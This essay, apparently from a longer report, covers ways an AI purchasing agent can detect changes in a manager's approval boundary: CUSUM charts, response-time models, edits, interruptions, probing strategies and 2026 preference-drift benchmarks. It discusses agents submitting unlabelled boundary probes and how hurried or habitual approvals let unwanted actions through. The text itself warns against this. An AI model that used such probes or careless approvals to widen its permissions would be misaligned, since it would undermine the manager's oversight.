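Many hospitals plot a running total of expected minus actual deaths that never resets. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) compares this plot with the CUSUM in simulations where a death rate that should be 1% is actually 2%, the same rates as for the purchasing manager. All patients had the same risk, and the CUSUM was set to give a false alarm about once every 1,300 patients. At the 200th patient, 32% of the CUSUM charts were over their limit, compared with 21% of the running totals. The running total was more often over its limit in the first 50 patients, but the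 simulated death rate was 2% from the start. If a surgeon had a run of good results before the rate rose, the running total would build up a surplus, and later deaths would have to use it up before the chart signalled. Likewise, a purchasing agent that relied on a running total and had fewer rejections than expected all year would be slow to notice a tightening in December.

A running total can also hide changes that cancel out. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combined a running total with a CUSUM and applied them to 10,974 operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon. One digestive surgeon had an unremarkable total after 145 operations, with 2.5 fewer serious complications than the model predicted. The CUSUM showed five separate stretches, three better than expected and two worse. Two of the good stretches began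 around the surgeon's return from a holiday. Similarly, a manager who was strict in spring and lenient in summer could have an annual total of rejections close to what the agent expected.

All of these charts depend on an unbiased risk estimate. Steiner and colleagues warned that if the estimate included factors that surgeons judge for themselves, a surgeon could exaggerate the risk and always appear to do better than predicted. A purchasing agent should likewise estimate each order's risk of rejection before it learns the principal's decision. If it decides afterwards that a rejected order must have been risky, it will explain away the evidence that the boundary has tightened.

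### How long the manager takes to decide

Each verdict also takes a certain amount of time, and people usually decide more slowly when they have no strong preference. The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology describes a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and moves towards approval at an average speed $v$, with random noise along the way. When it reaches $a$, the manager approves the order, and when it reaches $-a$, the manager rejects it. A larger $v$ means a stronger preference for approval, and a larger $a$ means a more careful manager. The model gives

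$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

With $a = 1.5$, if the manager's preference for some kind of order weakens from $v = 2$ to $v = 1$, approvals fall only from 99.8% to 95.3%, while the mean decision time rises from about 0.75 to 1.36 seconds. (These times are typical of laboratory choices between snacks; a purchase order would take longer.) The rejection rate rises nineteenfold, but the manager still approves 19 orders out of 20. The first rejection therefore takes a while to arrive, whereas a longer decision time can show up in the next approval.

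Under the model, an approval that takes $t$ seconds provides $1.5t - 1.5$ nats of evidence for the weaker preference, so any approval slower than one second is evidence of a change. After the change, the verdict and its timing together provide 0.68 nats per order on average, compared with 0.10 from the verdict alone. With false alarms 10,000 orders apart, a CUSUM would need about a dozen orders to detect the change using both, instead of about 50 using verdicts alone.

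Timing helps most when the verdicts are nearly unanimous. The next table gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely we can estimate $v$ from one observation. It is $a^2(1-\tanh^2(av))$ for the verdict alone and equals the mean decision time for the verdict and timing together.

| Preference v | Approval rate | Information from the verdict | Information from verdict and time | Ratio |
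|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.41 | 1.36 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.022 | 0.75 | 34 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.0011 | 0.50 | 450 |

When the manager almost always approves, one more approval gives almost no information, but the time it took still shows how strong the preference was. Timing adds no information when the manager is undecided and the verdict varies.

Decision times could reveal a loosening even to an agent that never files a bold order, whereas verdicts cannot if the boundary is sharp. If decision time depends on how far an order is from the boundary, the manager should approve cautious orders faster after the change. Suppose $v$ is proportional to that distance and matches the blurred boundary above. After the loosening to 2.576, the mean decision time for an order scoring 2.0 drops from 1.28 to 0.78 seconds. The agent could then gather 3 nats of evidence,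 enough to change even odds to 20 to one, from about 13 orders scoring between 1.8 and 2.0. That would take about eight weeks, whereas a run of approvals would take nearly two years to provide similar evidence.

### Experiments with response times

Those calculations assume that the manager behaves exactly as the model describes. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) fitted the model to three sets of human choices. In one, 42 people chose between pairs of food gambles, and their average value of $a$ was 1.44, close to the 1.5 used here. In another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed alternative.

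The researchers then simulated new choices and response times for each person and used a learning algorithm to find the person's favourite option within a limited total time. The algorithm made fewer errors when it used response times as well as choices, even without data on how much of each response time was spent reading the options rather than choosing. However, the simulated data were generated with the drift-diffusion model, so the results can't show how well the method works for people who don't fit that model.

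In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved a related result for models in which preferences depend linearly on an item's features. As preferences become stronger, the error of a method that uses only choices grows exponentially, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. They also found an improvement on a large set of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times.

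The evidence from actual response times is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses only the order of response times within similar groups, such as one person's answers, so that a generally slow reader doesn't seem to have weak preferences. In simulations, the method matched a standard one using 61% to 83% of the data. But when it was trained on 227 crowdworkers' comparisons of AI-written text, their recorded response times didn't help.

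They suspect the task itself was responsible. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Agreement between workers was a better guide to the strength of a preference, and using it improved the score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

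### Why a quick approval may not show a strong preference

A manager who approves an order quickly may like it or may not have read it. The drift-diffusion model can distinguish a manager who has become more permissive from one who is hurried. Both should decide faster, but the permissive manager should reject less, while the hurried one rejects more because hasty decisions contain more mistakes. For example, hurrying the manager by lowering $a$ from 1.5 to 1 while $v$ stays at 2 cuts the mean decision time from 0.75 to 0.48 seconds and raises the rejection rate from 0.25% to 1.8%. The model doesn't cover a manager who approves out of habit, who would also become faster and reject less. Willison calls the habit of clicking "OK" every few steps confirmation fatigue, and doesn't expect such approvals to keep an agent safe.

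Judges' reviews of search warrants show how little a decision time may reveal. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) found that judges took a median of three minutes to review applications from the police, and approved one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it. Longer applications should have taken more time if judges were reading them in full. But de Figueiredo told UConn Today that the correlation between length and review time was extremely weak, which suggests to him that judges only skim them (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, 2026).

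The study includes a caution, noted in a review on the legal site Jotwell, that nobody knows how long a judge should take to review an application properly. A judge who has seen many similar applications may need less time, and police officers may have learned what judges require. A purchasing manager would also speed up with practice, even if the boundary stayed the same.

If the agent starts attaching two pages of explanation to every order, a manager who reads them will take longer to approve and may look reluctant. Reviewing orders in batches also distorts the times. A manager who reviews the day's 24 orders at five o'clock may leave the first one waiting for eight hours and then approve it in ten seconds. The agent should therefore measure from when the manager opens an order, and compare approval times for orders of similar length reviewed by the same manager.

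The speed of an approval is not evidence of the user's preferences when no human made the decision, as with approvals by the classifier that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. Even when the user answers prompts manually, a long delay may only mean that they left the desk.

*Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes CUSUM charts for both operating time and a rare nerve injury. On one of two charts of operating time, a surgeon set off four alarms within 134 operations. Every operation has a duration, so researchers can update such a chart without waiting for an injury, just as the purchasing agent wouldn't have to wait for a rejection.

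### Edits, questions and reasons

A manager who dislikes part of an order may change it instead of rejecting it. Suppose the agent files an order that scores 2.3, and the manager removes the express delivery, lowering the score to 2.05, and then approves the order. A count of rejections would miss this change, just as a count of the surveillance court's denials leaves out its many modifications. But if the manager trims orders only as far as necessary, this one edit shows that the new boundary is close to 2.05.

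An edit can also show that the manager has become more permissive, which a rejection can't. If the manager replaces the cheap monitor in an order with a much better one, the agent learns that bolder orders may now be welcome, even though it had stopped proposing them. A question such as "why not buy for the whole year?" gives a similar hint. To use this evidence, the agent has to keep the original and final versions of each order.

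Early refusals can disappear from the record as well. In the warrant study, judges eventually approved 98% of applications but only about 93% on the first submission, so the initial refusal rate was more than three times the final one. If a manager sends orders back for changes, the agent should count those returns separately, because a stricter manager might return twice as many orders and still eventually approve nearly all of them.

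Stated reasons can make a few rejections much more informative. Suppose the manager rejected ten orders last year, none because of the supplier's data security, and the three rejections since then all mention it. Three rejections may be no more than usual, so the rejection rate may not show a change. But if the manager's concerns hadn't changed, the three rejections that mention data security would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 13, and the chance that they would all come last is 1 in 286. That figure overstates the evidence if the agent chose the test after noticing the pattern, because some other reason could just as easily have appeared three times. The three orders may also have come from one unusual supplier, and people don't always give their real reason.

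### Interruptions and standing approvals

People who supervise an AI agent can also stop it partway through a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

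Anthropic thinks experienced users had changed how they supervise. New users check each action before it happens and rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. Someone who looked only at the approvals could therefore think experienced users had become more permissive, or stricter if they looked only at the interruptions.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users changed the requirements partway through the task in only 5%. If that share is the same for all users, new users interrupt to change the requirements about once in 400 turns and experienced users about once in 220. The interruptions most likely to reveal a new preference are therefore about as rare as the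 manager's rejections, and an agent has to pick them out from many others.

The comparison has other weaknesses as a measure of preferences. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day, so the experienced group were unusually heavy users who may have differed from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Interventions may fall, too, because a more capable agent leaves less to correct. Among Anthropic's own staff, they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

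Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. A user's answers can reveal a change in either direction. If a user who used to pick the cautious option starts choosing the bolder one, the agent has evidence that the boundary has loosened, even if the user has rejected nothing. The agent should check that the choices it offers are similar to earlier ones, because users would also pick a bold option more often if it had become safer or cheaper.

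### Comparing the records

| Statistic | Change it can show | What the agent needs | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rejections | Tightening; loosening if the agent still files bold orders | All verdicts and the old rejection rate | A change in the agent's own boldness |
| Verdicts between the old and new boundary | Tightening; loosening if the agent still files bold orders | Boldness scores and a sharp, known boundary | Mistaken or missed rejections |
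| Actual minus expected rejections, or a risk-adjusted CUSUM | Tightening; loosening if the agent still files bold orders | Boldness scores and a fitted curve | Features missing from the model |
| Decision time | Both, possibly even from cautious orders | Time from opening an order to the verdict, for similar orders | Habit and inattention |
| Edits and partial approvals | Both | The original and final version of each order | How much time the manager has for editing |
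| Orders returned for changes | Mainly tightening | Every submission, including early drafts | Less complete first drafts |
| Stated reasons and questions | Both | The manager's comments | Reasons that are incomplete or specific to one order |
| Interruptions | Mainly tightening | A log of interruptions and their causes | Harder tasks or a new style of supervision |
| Standing approvals | Mainly loosening | Dated changes to permissions | Fatigue or convenience |
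| Answers to the agent's questions | Both | The options offered and the one chosen | A change in the options |

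## When is it worth testing the boundary on purpose?

An agent that has stopped filing bold orders may have little or no evidence of whether the manager has become more permissive. It can get that evidence with a *boundary probe*, a question or proposal that it submits to learn where the boundary now is. Probes have drawbacks, so the agent has to decide which ones to submit and how often.

### Choosing what to observe

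Statisticians call the study of this choice *controlled sensing*. Their standard example is a surveillance sensor that can point at only one place at a time. If something changes elsewhere, the sensor records nothing unusual, so the observer has to decide where to look as well as when to raise an alarm.

Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, proved a limit on how fast any such observer can be. Let $D_a$ be the average evidence for the change that one observation gives after action $a$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ no more than 10%, the average delay is at least

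$$\min\left\{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{20\,\max_a D_a},\ \frac{m}{2}\right\}.$$

The first term has the same form as Lorden's limit, with the divergence for the most informative action in the denominator. The second term covers detectors that usually wait until after observation $m$. If $D_a$ is zero for every available action, no choice of observations can reveal the change.

For the purchasing agent, an action is the kind of order it submits. Suppose the inconsistent manager's blurred boundary loosens from 2.326 to 2.576. The table shows the average evidence from one verdict after the change, and roughly how many verdicts would move the agent from even odds to 20 to 1 that the boundary has loosened.

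| Boldness of the order | Old chance of rejection | New chance of rejection | Evidence per verdict, in nats | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 0.0002 | 16,000 |
| 2.0 | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.027 | 110 |
| 2.326 | 50% | 7.6% | 0.42 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 85% | 32% | 0.72 | 4 |
| 3.0 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 0.022 | 130 |

The best probe lies between the old and new boundaries. An order that scores 3.0, far more than the manager ever allowed, is about as uninformative as one that scores 2.0, because the manager would almost certainly reject it whether or not the limit had moved a little.

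### When the observer does not know what changed

The agent can pick the best probe only if it knows what kind of change to look for. The manager might have relaxed the limit on price, new suppliers, or contracts that are hard to cancel. Gopalan and colleagues designed a rule for cases where the kind of change is unknown. With a small probability ε, the agent takes a random action. Otherwise, it uses the random observations to estimate which change is most likely, and takes the action most informative about that change. It also keeps a CUSUM statistic for each possible change, computed only from the non-random observations, and uses these statistics to decide when to raise the alarm.

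They tested the rule on a row of locations where a change affected only one. The observer could check a single location at a time and chose at random 20% of the time. These are the average delays, in observations:

| Locations | Observer who knows where to look | Rule of Gopalan and colleagues | Random choice every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 158 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 196 | 616 |
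| 25 | 31 | 253 | 764 |

With 25 locations, choosing at random takes about 25 times as long to detect a change as knowing where to look. The rule removes about two thirds of that delay. It still takes four to eight times as long as an observer who knows what changed, which suggests that a hint from the manager about the kind of change could help more than a better algorithm.

*Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) criticised several parts of this work. The false-alarm limit covers only the first $m$ observations, so a detector could satisfy it by always raising an alarm at observation $m+1$. The proven upper and lower limits on the delay differ by a factor of more than 160. Choosing at random 20% of the time forever makes detection about 25% slower than necessary. The rule also estimates the change from the whole record, so a long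 stable period before the change can distort the estimate. A purchasing agent with the same flaw would take longer to notice a change in a manager's preferences if it had worked with that manager for a long time.

Their own method estimates the change from a window of recent observations and takes some actions at random. The share of random actions shrinks towards zero as the required time between false alarms, γ, grows. They proved that the method's worst-case delay approaches $\ln\gamma / \max_a D_a$, the best possible even for an observer who knew the nature of the change. In simulations with ten data streams, three of which changed, it detected the change faster than a greedy method that watches one stream until the evidence there either triggers an alarm or falls to zero.

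The greedy method can get stuck on a stream that has changed only slightly. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten streams, two of which shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation and one by a full standard deviation. With normally distributed data, an observation of the strongly shifted stream gives 100 times as much evidence as an observation of a slightly shifted one. The paper's method scores each stream by the average evidence it has given recently, plus a bonus that is larger for streams the observer has seldom checked, and picks the stream with the highest score. It restarts these scores at regular intervals so that it doesn't keep favouring whichever stream looked best before the change.

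When false alarms were equally far apart, this method had shorter delays than the 2023 method, the greedy method and checking each stream in turn. It also needed less computation than the 2023 method, which considers every possible set of changed streams, or 1,023 sets for ten streams. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FAST*, applied a similar idea to curves and surfaces, with up to 500 possible measuring points but only 25 measurements at a time. Their method performed almost as well as an observer who knew the change in advance. They warn that an observer who explores too little may never detect a local change.

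Veeravalli and colleagues note that their analysis assigns every action the same penalty. This is reasonable for a sensor, because pointing it somewhere else has little downside. A purchasing agent's ordinary orders are useful in themselves, but a probe takes up the manager's time and may lead to a purchase nobody wants.

### Sellers who test their prices

Sellers face a closer version of the agent's problem, because testing a different price can cost them revenue. A seller offers a price and sees only whether the customer buys. The most the customer would pay is hidden, like the manager's boundary, and may change without notice.

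*On the Minimax Complexity of Pricing in a Changing Environment* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2011) studies a seller who knows how customers behave before and after a change but not when the change happens. Besbes and Zeevi measured each pricing strategy by its *regret*, the revenue it loses compared with a seller who knows the date in advance. They derived lower bounds on worst-case regret, found strategies that match them apart from a constant factor, and examined when the best strategies need price experiments.

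Whether ordinary sales are enough depends on what happens at the price the seller already charges. Suppose a customer offered a price $p$ buys with probability $1 - 0.5p$. The best price is 1.00, and half of the customers buy. Here are two ways in which demand might change:

| | Before | Demand falls | Customers become more sensitive to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a purchase at price p | 1 − 0.5p | 0.8 − 0.5p | 1.4 − 0.9p |
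| Share who buy at 1.00 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Best price | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

If demand falls, the seller doesn't need experiments. A CUSUM on ordinary sales, set to give one false alarm per 10,000 customers, would detect the drop after about 70 customers. If customers become more sensitive to price, half of them still buy at 1.00, so the seller can never detect the change from ordinary sales. It loses 8% of the achievable revenue until it tries another price.

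Testing with a smaller price change isn't necessarily cheaper. If demand hasn't changed, a seller who charges 0.80 needs about 210 customers to move from even odds to 20-to-1 odds against the greater price sensitivity. At 1.30, the seller needs only about 80. Each customer costs more at 1.30, but either test gives up roughly four units of revenue in total, the amount eight ordinary customers bring in.

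Regret also grows at different rates for the two kinds of change. Suppose demand changes once during a period with $T$ customers, and the seller wants few false alarms over the whole period. If the seller can detect the change from ordinary sales, the delay and the regret both grow with the logarithm of $T$. Otherwise, the seller has to test some fraction of customers. The cost of testing is proportional to that fraction times $T$, while the loss from late discovery is inversely proportional to the fraction. With the fraction that minimizes their sum, regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. Going from 10,000 customers to a million raises the logarithmic regret by half and the square-root regret tenfold.

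The same two rates appear when demand is unknown but never changes. *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions* (2016) presents a strategy with logarithmic regret. It also explains why regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case if all the possible demand curves cross at the price that is best under one of them. Sales at that price can't show which curve is correct, so the seller has to try other prices to learn, and loses revenue if the original price was the best one.

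### Gradual and repeated changes

In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi dropped the assumption that the seller knows what demand will look like after the change, and limited only the total amount of change. They found that gradual changes cost the seller more than sudden ones, because each step may be too small to be worth detecting, but the steps add up. They proved that worst-case regret then grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of periods, so going from 10,000 periods to a million raises this lower bound about 22-fold.

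Their solution is to test on a schedule and discard old results, without trying to detect each change. The seller picks two test prices and charges each once in every $n$ periods, where $n$ is at least $2T^{1/3}$ and $T$ is the total number of periods. It estimates demand only from the tests in the last $n^2$ periods. With the smallest allowed $n$, a seller with a million periods would test in 1% of them and rely on the latest 400 tests. With 1,000 periods, it would test in 10% and rely on the latest 40. The seller keeps testing even when demand seems unchanged, because it may be unable to detect a gradual change early.

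For sudden changes, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing under Non-Stationarity*, combined pricing with a change detector that accounts for many features of the customer and product. Each time the detector finds a change, the seller starts learning again and tests prices more often than before. Regret grows with the square root of the number of changes, rather than in proportion to it as with earlier methods, so four times as many changes only double the regret. They also proved that no method can improve on the square root. In their simulations of sudden changes, detecting changes and starting again generally worked better than gradually forgetting old data.

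Zhao and colleagues also examined records from an American online lender that offered car loans at different interest rates. Besbes and Zeevi had split the same data by hand into two six-month periods and found that borrowers responded to interest rates differently in each. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method to locate the changes and found three. Their analysis suggests that a lender could lose significant revenue if its pricing method assumes stable demand. The data show that patterns in real yes-or-no decisions can change several times within a short record, though they can't show how often a manager's standards change.

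### A simple rule for how often to probe

The purchasing agent can weigh the cost of testing against the cost of a late discovery in the same way. Suppose a fraction $r$ of its proposals are probes, each costing $c$. Probing then costs $cr$ per proposal on average.

Changes happen at an average rate of $n$ per proposal, and each one costs $L$ per proposal until the agent notices it. If the next probe always reveals the change, the agent waits about $1/r$ proposals, so each change costs $L/r$. The total cost per proposal is

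$$cr + \frac{nL}{r}.$$

Setting the derivative, $c - nL/r^2$, to zero gives the cheapest rate:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{nL}{c}}.$$

If the manager's preferences change once in 10,000 orders on average and $L$ equals $c$, the best probing rate is 1%. At 120 orders a week, the agent would submit about one probe a week and notice a change after about 100 orders. Over 10,000 orders, it would submit 100 probes and lose as much from an unnoticed change as from the probes.

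The agent doesn't need precise estimates to use the rule. Probing twice or half as often as the best rate raises the total loss by only 25%. Errors in the inputs also have a reduced effect on the rate because the rule takes a square root. If changes are four times as common as the agent thinks, the best rate is only twice what it calculated. The best rate still rises as changes become more common, which helps explain why Zhao and colleagues test more after each change they find, since every change is evidence that changes are common.

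Setting $L$ equal to $c$ overstates the loss from a small loosening. When the boundary moves from 2.326 to 2.576, only one drafted order in 200 gets a different verdict. If wrongly withholding an order does as much harm as a probe, $L$ is $c/200$. The best rate then falls to about 0.07%, or one probe every 12 weeks.

The rule makes several other assumptions:

- Changes are sudden and equally likely at any time. If a new finance director brings a 10% chance of a change in the next 120 orders, the best rate for that week rises from 1% to about 2.9%.
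- One probe settles the matter. If the agent needs four, it should probe twice as often, and the minimum cost also doubles.
- Probes come at random. If the agent spaces them evenly, the average wait is half as long, and the best rate drops from 1% to 0.7%.
- Ordinary orders reveal nothing.

The last assumption often fails, and then the agent needs fewer probes. If ordinary orders reveal a change with probability $s$ each, the best probing rate is

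$$r = \sqrt{\frac{nL}{c}} - s,$$

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the boundary is sharp, the manager is attentive and the agent files everything up to the old boundary. After the tightening to 2.054, about one order in 99 gets an unexpected rejection, so $s$ is just over 1%. With the other numbers as before, the agent shouldn't probe for a tightening at all. For a loosening, $s$ is zero and the full 1% applies. The same reasoning explains why the seller needs price experiments only when ordinary sales are uninformative.

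### What probing does to the principal

One extra question a week is a small burden for a manager who reviews 120 orders, but the burden grows if the agent tests each aspect of the manager's preferences separately. Testing ten aspects once a week each would add ten decisions a week, most of which would confirm that nothing has changed.

Probes can also distort the rejection record. If 1% of orders are probes for a loosening and the manager rejects nearly all of them, the overall rejection rate rises from 1% to about 2%. The CUSUM treats this rise as a sign of tightening. The agent should label probes in its log and leave them out of the count.

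Repeated probes can look like an attempt to wear the manager down, and sometimes they would have that effect. At a rate of 1%, the agent submits about 62 probes a year. Suppose the manager's preferences never change, but 5% of the probes are approved by mistake. The agent would receive about three mistaken approvals a year, with a 96% chance of at least one. If it became bolder after each approval, it would gradually move past a limit the manager still wanted. The agent shouldn't treat one approved probe as a new permission. It should ask whether the manager meant to allow orders of that kind, and it shouldn't resubmit a rejected order unless something relevant has changed.

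Experiments may also alter the preferences or behaviour they measure. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) models sellers who vary their prices around the usual one to learn how demand responds. Buyers in the model correctly anticipate the range of experimental prices. A buyer who expects a lower price soon may wait for it, so sales during the experiment can differ from sales under a lasting price. Likewise, a manager who knows that the agent regularly tests the limit might reject a reasonable order to discourage further tests. Or a manager who sees bold orders every week might start to regard them as normal, which would move the boundary.

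The most serious objection to probing is that a mistaken approval can do harm. If the manager catches a share $k$ of unacceptable probes and an approved one does harm $H$, the expected loss from such a probe is $c + (1-k)H$, where $c$ is the loss from taking up the manager's attention. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate, if $H$ is 100 times $c$, the expected loss is about 87 times $c$, and the best probing rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

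Even then, the formula gives a nonzero amount of probing for any finite harm, however large. That makes it the wrong way to decide whether an agent may try to delete a company's backups to see if anyone objects. When an action is dangerous or hard to reverse, the agent should ask about it in a way that ensures a careless click can't carry it out.

### Ways to ask

The agent can choose among several forms of probe:

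| Form | Cost of a mistaken approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real proposal in the ordinary queue | The agent carries out an unwanted order | The manager may approve it without noticing |
| Real proposal openly labelled as a probe | The same, but a mistake is less likely | The manager may judge it more strictly than usual |
| Hypothetical question | None, if the agent confirms before acting | The answer may differ from a real decision |
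| Scheduled review of old rejections | None, if the agent confirms before acting | It may come long after the change |

A proposal that is not labelled as a test gets the most realistic verdict, but that verdict depends on the manager's attention as well as the boundary. The proposal also misleads the manager if the agent has no real use for the order and submits it only as a test. Unlabelled proposals are therefore best kept for orders that the company could use and easily cancel.

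Labeling a boundary probe solves much of the attention problem. The agent could write, "This costs more than you usually approve. Would you like me to order it anyway?" The manager then knows what the decision is about, so approval is better evidence of a changed preference. The same label would defeat the purpose of a test item.

Hypothetical questions let the agent search for the boundary quickly, while real orders with exactly the right scores might take months to turn up. Suppose a sharp boundary lies between 2.3 and 3.1. If the agent asks about the midpoint of the remaining range each time, it can narrow the range to 0.05 with four questions. However, a manager who imagines an order may overlook details that would matter in a real one, so the agent should label the next real order near the new limit and check that the answer still holds.

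Old rejections are useful in scheduled reviews. Under the original boundary, about half of the orders the manager rejected would have scored between 2.326 and 2.576. If the boundary has since loosened to 2.576 and the agent asks about five randomly chosen rejections, there is a 97% chance that the manager would now approve at least one. An agent that has long withheld bold orders will have few recent rejections, so it should add some of the withheld orders to the review. The review can also detect a tightening if it includes a few of the boldest approved orders.

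With a review every quarter, a change would go unnoticed for about six and a half weeks on average, compared with less than a week for random probes at a rate of 1%. But the manager would answer perhaps ten questions in one sitting every three months, instead of facing a surprise every week. For small loosenings, the rule calls for a probe only every 12 weeks, so a quarterly review is frequent enough and avoids the risk of an unwanted purchase. The agent can bring the review forward after a new budget or a change of manager.

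## How well do AI systems notice changed preferences from few corrections?

In 2026, several research groups changed a simulated user's preferences partway through a test and measured how well an AI system adapted. Most of these systems received far more feedback than a purchasing agent gets from a manager who rejects one order in a hundred.

### Learning from explicit corrections

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps written notes on each user. If its notes don't settle what to do, it can ask the user one question before acting. If it makes a mistake, the user corrects it. The researchers tested it on household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, and on choosing products in an online shop. They used language models to simulate the users, but judged the purchases with a fixed set of rules.

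The agent began with no notes and learned the preferences of 40 household users and 20 shoppers. The researchers then tested it on new tasks without feedback. Next, they replaced each user's preferences without telling the agent and repeated the original learning tasks. A final test, also without feedback, measured how well the agent had revised its notes.

The swap came without warning, but the user's corrections could reveal it. In one example, the agent fetched herbal tea, and the user replied that they had completely changed their mind and now preferred coffee. A language model first judges whether such a reply contains personal information. If it does, the system summarises the reply and either updates the closest existing note or adds a new one. The published prompts also include a drift detector, which has the model judge whether a stated preference has changed and lists wording to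 look for, such as "used to like X, but" and "changed my mind about".

The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each version of the agent got right.

| Version | Household, before the swap | Household, after | Shopping, before the swap | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Notes from questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Notes from corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
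| Notes from both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, an agent that could only ask questions did worse after the swap than an agent with no notes. The first agent's notes made it confident, so it stopped asking even though it was often wrong. The shopping results are less clear, because the same version improved after the swap but stayed 14 points behind the full system. A better language model didn't solve the household problem. When Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, the full system's score after the swap rose to 78.8%, while the version that could only ask questions scored 35.1%.

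They also proved that some feedback after the action is necessary. Suppose the right action changes once during $T$ tasks, the change is equally likely to come at any task, and nothing the agent sees before acting depends on when it comes. By task $t$, the change has happened with probability $t/T$, so an agent without corrections errs on that task with probability at least the smaller of $t/T$ and $1-t/T$. Over all $T$ tasks, this adds up to at least about $T/4$ expected mistakes, or 250 in 1,000 tasks. If the agent instead receives a correction that reveals the right action after every mistake, it makes at most one mistake per change.

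### When the principal says nothing

The agent's notes don't change if the user gives no feedback after an action, such as when a manager approves an order without comment. A bare "denied" may not help much either, since it contains none of the wording in the drift detector's list, and the first filter could discard it for lack of personal information. The simulated users gave more helpful feedback, because when the agent bought the wrong product, the shop's rules identified the feature that made it unacceptable.

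The shopping test also gives the agent feedback when it declines to buy anything even though an acceptable product is available, which the rules treat as a mistake. If the agent got feedback only on its purchases, it could miss that the principal now accepts products they used to reject.

### Inferring a change from a life event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out a preference change that the user never states. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event, such as a promotion, changes some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, although later conversations sometimes reveal them. In one case, a user who liked philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct, practical frameworks.

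The benchmark has 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies to the user. The model must choose the reply that suits the user's current preferences. If the user had expressed a preference that later changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. The model gets only the past conversations and no corrections.

Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five other model runs had answered wrongly without the history. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models leaned toward the outdated preference in this way, but that explains only a small part of the low scores. Average accuracy was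 25.1% for preferences that had changed and 27.9% for those that hadn't, so the models also struggled when there was no change.

In a smaller experiment with newer models, Li and colleagues separated the difficulty of finding the evidence from that of understanding it. On 200 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history. When given only the relevant conversations, they scored no better, at 27.0% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Part of the remaining difficulty may come from the questions themselves. When three people saw the old preference and the life event in a sample of 60 cases, at least two picked the intended new preference in 87% of the cases, and all three did in only 70%.

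Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it saw only the ten passages from the history that a standard keyword search matched most closely to the question. The search found the conversation about the life event slightly less often than a random draw would have. A purchasing agent could have the same problem if it searched its records for earlier monitor orders, because an email about a hiring freeze might explain the manager's new standard without mentioning monitors.

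### How often people's preferences changed

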